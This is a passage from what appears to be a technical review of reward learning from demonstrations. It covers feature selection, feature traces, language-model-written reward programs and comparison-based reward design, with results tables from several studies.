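| Supervised fine-tuning, then maximising the two ratings | 73.8% | – |

Direct preference optimisation trained the model to prefer the demonstrated answers to its own. With 4,000 demonstrations, the learned reward helped when added to supervised fine-tuning but was a poor replacement for it. With 500, it did better than supervised fine-tuning even on its own. Maximising only the ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to balance the features. In a second test with a different model, adding PARED to supervised fine-tuning raised the result from 50.1% to 61.8%.

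Despite the paper's title, language models were both the demonstrator and the judge in these tests. Given what Orsini and colleagues found about synthetic demonstrations, the advantage may differ with answers written by people.

A learned reward can also improve answers without further training. When Wiliński and colleagues used one to pick the best of 16 answers from another model, the judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative 58.2% of the time. The classifier was much better at telling the demonstrator's answers from the model's than at choosing among the 16 candidates, probably because the candidates were so similar.

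## Choosing and learning the features, from 2021

In Google Maps, the reward's inputs mattered more than the objective. A designer who writes the features by hand may leave out something the demonstrator cares about. Giving a neural network the raw state avoids that risk, but the network needs more demonstrations and may learn coincidental patterns in them.

### How an omitted feature distorts the others

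Suppose the fast road charges a toll by day but not at night. A driver who follows the softmax rule has a weight of −2 on delay and −3 on the toll. By day, the fast road is worth −3 and the slow one −2, so the driver takes the slow road 73% of the time. At night, the fast road is worth 0, and the driver takes the slow one only 12% of the time. If half the trips are by day, the slow road's overall share is 42.5%. A learner whose only feature is delay matches that share with a weight of −0.30, about a seventh of the true one. With daytime trips alone, the estimated weight would be +1, which wrongly implies that the driver prefers delay.

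More trips of the same kind would not correct either estimate. The earlier bound for nearly linear rewards doesn't help much, because it grows with the size of the omitted part. With the toll added as a feature, the mixed trips give the right weights. Daytime trips alone would still reveal only the difference between the two weights, as with the motorway before the roadworks.

A raw state contains the toll along with everything else, which causes the opposite problem. *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. The Gaussian process and deep reward methods of the 2010s also had to learn which inputs mattered from demonstrations alone.

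### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and colleagues ask people for a second kind of input, which they call a feature trace. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature should fall steadily along the way, but the person never has to put a number on it. A neural network f then learns that each state s in the trace has a higher value than any later state s′, using

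P(s ranks above s′) = exp f(s) / ( exp f(s) + exp f(s′) ).

A second term in the training loss moves the feature's values at the start of all the traces towards one number and its values at the end towards another. The average trace had 31 states, which makes 465 pairs of states, so ten traces give about 4,650 comparisons. Once each feature has its own network, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits one weight per feature from a few ordinary demonstrations.

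The researchers compared feature teaching with a deep maximum entropy learner that received 27 numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects. The hardest reward combined height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. For this task, feature teaching used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, and the deep learner used up to 30 demonstrations. Because traces are shorter than demonstrations, feature teaching used roughly 1,100 recorded states and the deep learner roughly 1,900.

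Feature teaching came closer to the true reward than the deep learner did with most amounts of data. The deep learner produced equally good trajectories when only height mattered, but worse ones when the reward had two or three features. The difference in trajectory quality was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the one-feature task.

The feature networks were also "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, because the two happened to be correlated in the data. The researchers therefore gave each network only one kind of input, which someone who knew the task still had to choose.

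In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' features than to untrained networks. When the robot lacked only one feature, a volunteer's version of it led to a better reward than the deep learner's. When all three features came from volunteers, they gave no reliable advantage. The comparison favored the deep learner in one way, because it had expert demonstrations from a physical robot. But the researchers told the volunteers which features to teach, which nobody would do in a real home.

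The robot can sometimes detect for itself that it is missing a feature. When a person pushes the arm, it calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something else, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

### Selecting from a large set of candidates

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select features without extra input from people. Their candidate features are all the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 14 candidates for a pole balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. Matching the demonstrator's average for every candidate would also match the mean and covariance of the states the demonstrator visited.

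To choose a subset, they use the fact that under maximum entropy the log-probability of a trajectory is its reward minus a constant. A feature that belongs in the reward should therefore help to predict that log-probability:

1. Estimate how densely the demonstrations cover the area around each state.
2. Add up the logarithms of these densities along each demonstrated trajectory, as if its states were independent.
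3. Score each candidate by how well its total along a trajectory predicts the result, using a standard F-statistic.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and fit their weights by maximum entropy, with reinforcement learning as the inner loop.

Scoring candidates one at a time makes the procedure quick but can cause it to miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. The densities also reflect the system's dynamics, so a state may be common because the system passes through it to reach other states, whether or not the demonstrator likes it.

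The tests used 100 or 200 trajectories from trained policies on each of three control tasks. The table shows the average true reward of the resulting policies, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
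| Automatic selection | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks, even though the researchers revised them repeatedly. Keeping every candidate feature worked on two tasks but failed on the cart and pole, and the researchers attribute that failure to noise or accidental correlations. These are small problems, and the policies ran in the environment the demonstrations came from, so the results don't measure transfer to other environments.

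### Language models that mark what matters

A language model can supply some of the common sense that a handful of demonstrations lacks. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant, in this case the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward network if its output changes. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but the network would then lose relevant information if the language model wrongly marked even one number as irrelevant.

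If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model also receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It then proposes instructions that would explain the difference. Hwang and colleagues report rewards up to 15% better than those of earlier language-conditioned methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. Masks remove irrelevant inputs, but they cannot separate two relevant ones that always vary together, such as the delay and the daytime toll.

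### Reward programs written from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole reward as a Python program. The procedure is an evolutionary search:

1. Show the language model some demonstrated states and some from random behaviour, and ask for several programs that score the demonstrated ones higher.
2. Rate each program by how well it separates the two groups, using the discriminator from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.
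3. Pick a program, favouring those with high ratings. Give the language model its code and examples that it scored wrongly, and ask for a corrected version.
4. Keep the best programs and repeat, for up to 100 rounds.
5. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples and start again.

One early program gave yellow the colour code for purple, and the search corrected this after seeing examples that the program had scored wrongly.

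The main tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table shows the success rates of agents trained on each reward.

| Task | True reward | Generative adversarial imitation, 2,000 demonstrations | Reward program, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
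| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Move two balls to the correct rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on a learned program can work better than training on the true reward, because the true reward comes only on success, while the program also rewards progress towards the goal. The gap between the last two columns overstates the advantage of code, because the adversarial method's input was pictures of the grid, while the programs were given a table listing the type and colour of every object.

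On three of four simulated walking bodies in MuJoCo, the programs did slightly better than adversarial imitation with 200 demonstrations. They did worse on the fourth, Humanoid, which has the most state variables. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model. Sapora and colleagues expect code to do badly on images, since it is hard to write a program that recognises a cat.

On the two-door task, the search often produced a program that ignored the order in which the doors were opened. On the two-ball task, it sometimes produced one that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The best programs still separated demonstrations from random behaviour perfectly on every BabyAI task. Random agents rarely open both doors in any order, so a program could tell their behaviour from the demonstrations without checking the order. Adding a trajectory with the doors opened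 in the wrong order fixes the program, but someone has to think of adding it, or the agent has to make that mistake in step 5.

A test on Android phones had the same weakness. The demonstrations showed people using the Clock app, and the negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the Clock app could have separated them. The published timer program does check the digits. A comment in its code also says that entering the right time counts as success even if the timer has not started, so users can read this rule and decide whether they agree with it.

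### Features that the demonstrations leave undetermined

Even with the right features, a person may not demonstrate all of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a trajectory τ as proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ) ),

where θᵢ is the true weight on feature i and βᵢ is how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. Only the product of the two affects behaviour. Someone who cares about the laptop but forgot about it (θ = 3, β = 0) behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care (θ = 0, β = 1), and standard methods assume the second.

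A robot can detect which features it is uncertain about. If people control a feature, it should vary little between demonstrations. One method simulates how much each feature varies when a policy optimises it and when a policy ignores it, then checks which case the demonstrations resemble. A language model filters out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It gives the new demonstrations more weight for that feature and less for the other features.

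If the laptop always stood in a far corner, its distance from the arm might hardly vary, and a robot using this test could mistake that for careful control.

In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people each gave three extra demonstrations per task under three conditions. On a scale where the full range of true rewards is 1, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. These effects are small, and part of the benefit of naming the feature came from the different weighting, which is justified only when it is known what people were attending to.

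In October 2026, the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first learn a probability distribution over the weights from ten demonstrations. They keep it for well-demonstrated features, make it flat for doubtful ones and concentrate it near zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative, usually a pair that differs in a doubtful feature.

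In simulation, this gave rewards 13.0% better than standard comparison learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted distribution and an explanation of what to look at each improved the reward, and using both improved it more.

With explanations, the reward improved at first and then got worse in simulations with one doubtful feature, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the rest. One participant similarly complained of not knowing how much priority to give the named feature. People found comparisons much less physically demanding than demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire), but overall workload did not differ significantly. In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which features were doubtful, so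 neither study tested the detection step with real people.

### Building the reward from comparisons alone

Other recent methods use no demonstrations, so they are not strictly inverse reinforcement learning, but they also address the problem of finding features. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task and write a few features as Python functions, with a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The reward is a weighted sum of the features.

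To learn the weights, the method generates pairs of hypothetical trajectories by drawing feature totals at random from their ranges, then collects judgments of which is better. This can separate features that always occur together in real data. For example, a question could compare a slow trip with a toll to a fast trip without one, even if no such roads exist. The method doesn't require running a policy, but some of the trajectories may be impossible.

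The researchers measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A language model answered the questions using a realistic description of the goals. On one insulin-dosing reward, the new method scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one traffic reward, the new method scored about 0 and direct writing scored 0.27. Even with a very detailed description, the new method scored only 0.20 on that traffic reward and 0.32 on one of the pandemic rewards.

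In a separate test, simulated comparisons based on the true reward generally gave better results. But no human answered any questions, and the simulated judge was a model that the researchers had fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories, which may have inflated the scores.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a more formal procedure but reports no experiments. The designer lists objectives, keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and then finds something measurable for each. An algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers the rest, counting a measurement as covered if the set covers all its causes. This can lose information when the reward is linear. If the risk of a collision depends on the combination of speed and following distance, a linear reward that replaces the risk with those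 two causes can't represent the combination, which is the same problem as with the police rule.

Each question about the weights rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This efficiency depends on every answer being correct, because one wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights.

### Demonstrations, inspection and transfer

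The table compares the methods by what they learn from and how easily a person can check the result.

| Method | Learns from | Input in the main tests | Readable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | Demonstrations and feature traces | Up to 3 demonstrations and 30 traces | Weights, but features only as plots |
| Baimukashev and colleagues | Demonstrations | 100 or 200 demonstrations | Yes |
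| Hwang and colleagues | Demonstrations and instructions | Varied | Masks only |
| Sapora and colleagues | Demonstrations | 8 per BabyAI task | Yes, as code |
| Merker and colleagues, May 2026 | Demonstrations | 10, then up to 5 more | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues, October 2026 | Demonstrations, then comparisons | 10 demonstrations, then about 10 comparisons | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Comparisons | 1,000 or 2,000 simulated comparisons | Yes |
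| Shi and Knox | Comparisons | None | Yes |

The methods that learn from the fewest demonstrations all rely on other sources of knowledge, such as a teacher's traces, a language model or a designer's list of features. If that knowledge is wrong, a small set of demonstrations is unlikely to reveal the error.

There is little evidence on transfer. Bobu and colleagues tested a feature with the laptop in a new position, and the BabyAI agents faced newly generated grids. The Android rewards came from recordings of people and were then used to train agents in a separate simulator. These are useful tests of new situations, but none changed what the actions do, and the ambiguity from potential shaping matters when that changes.

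Reading the reward program can reveal some transfer problems in advance. One program that Sapora and colleagues publish gives 100 for facing the target object, and otherwise 1/(1 + d) per step, where d is the distance to the object. An agent standing beside the object but facing away gets 0.5 per step. BabyAI episodes end on success and last at most 100 steps in these tests, so waiting there earns at most 50, less than the 100 for facing the object. In a 300-step episode, waiting would earn up to 150, and the agent would do better by never turning to face the object. Rewarding only the change in 1/(1 + d) from one step to the next, as potential shaping does, would remove nearly all the benefit of waiting.
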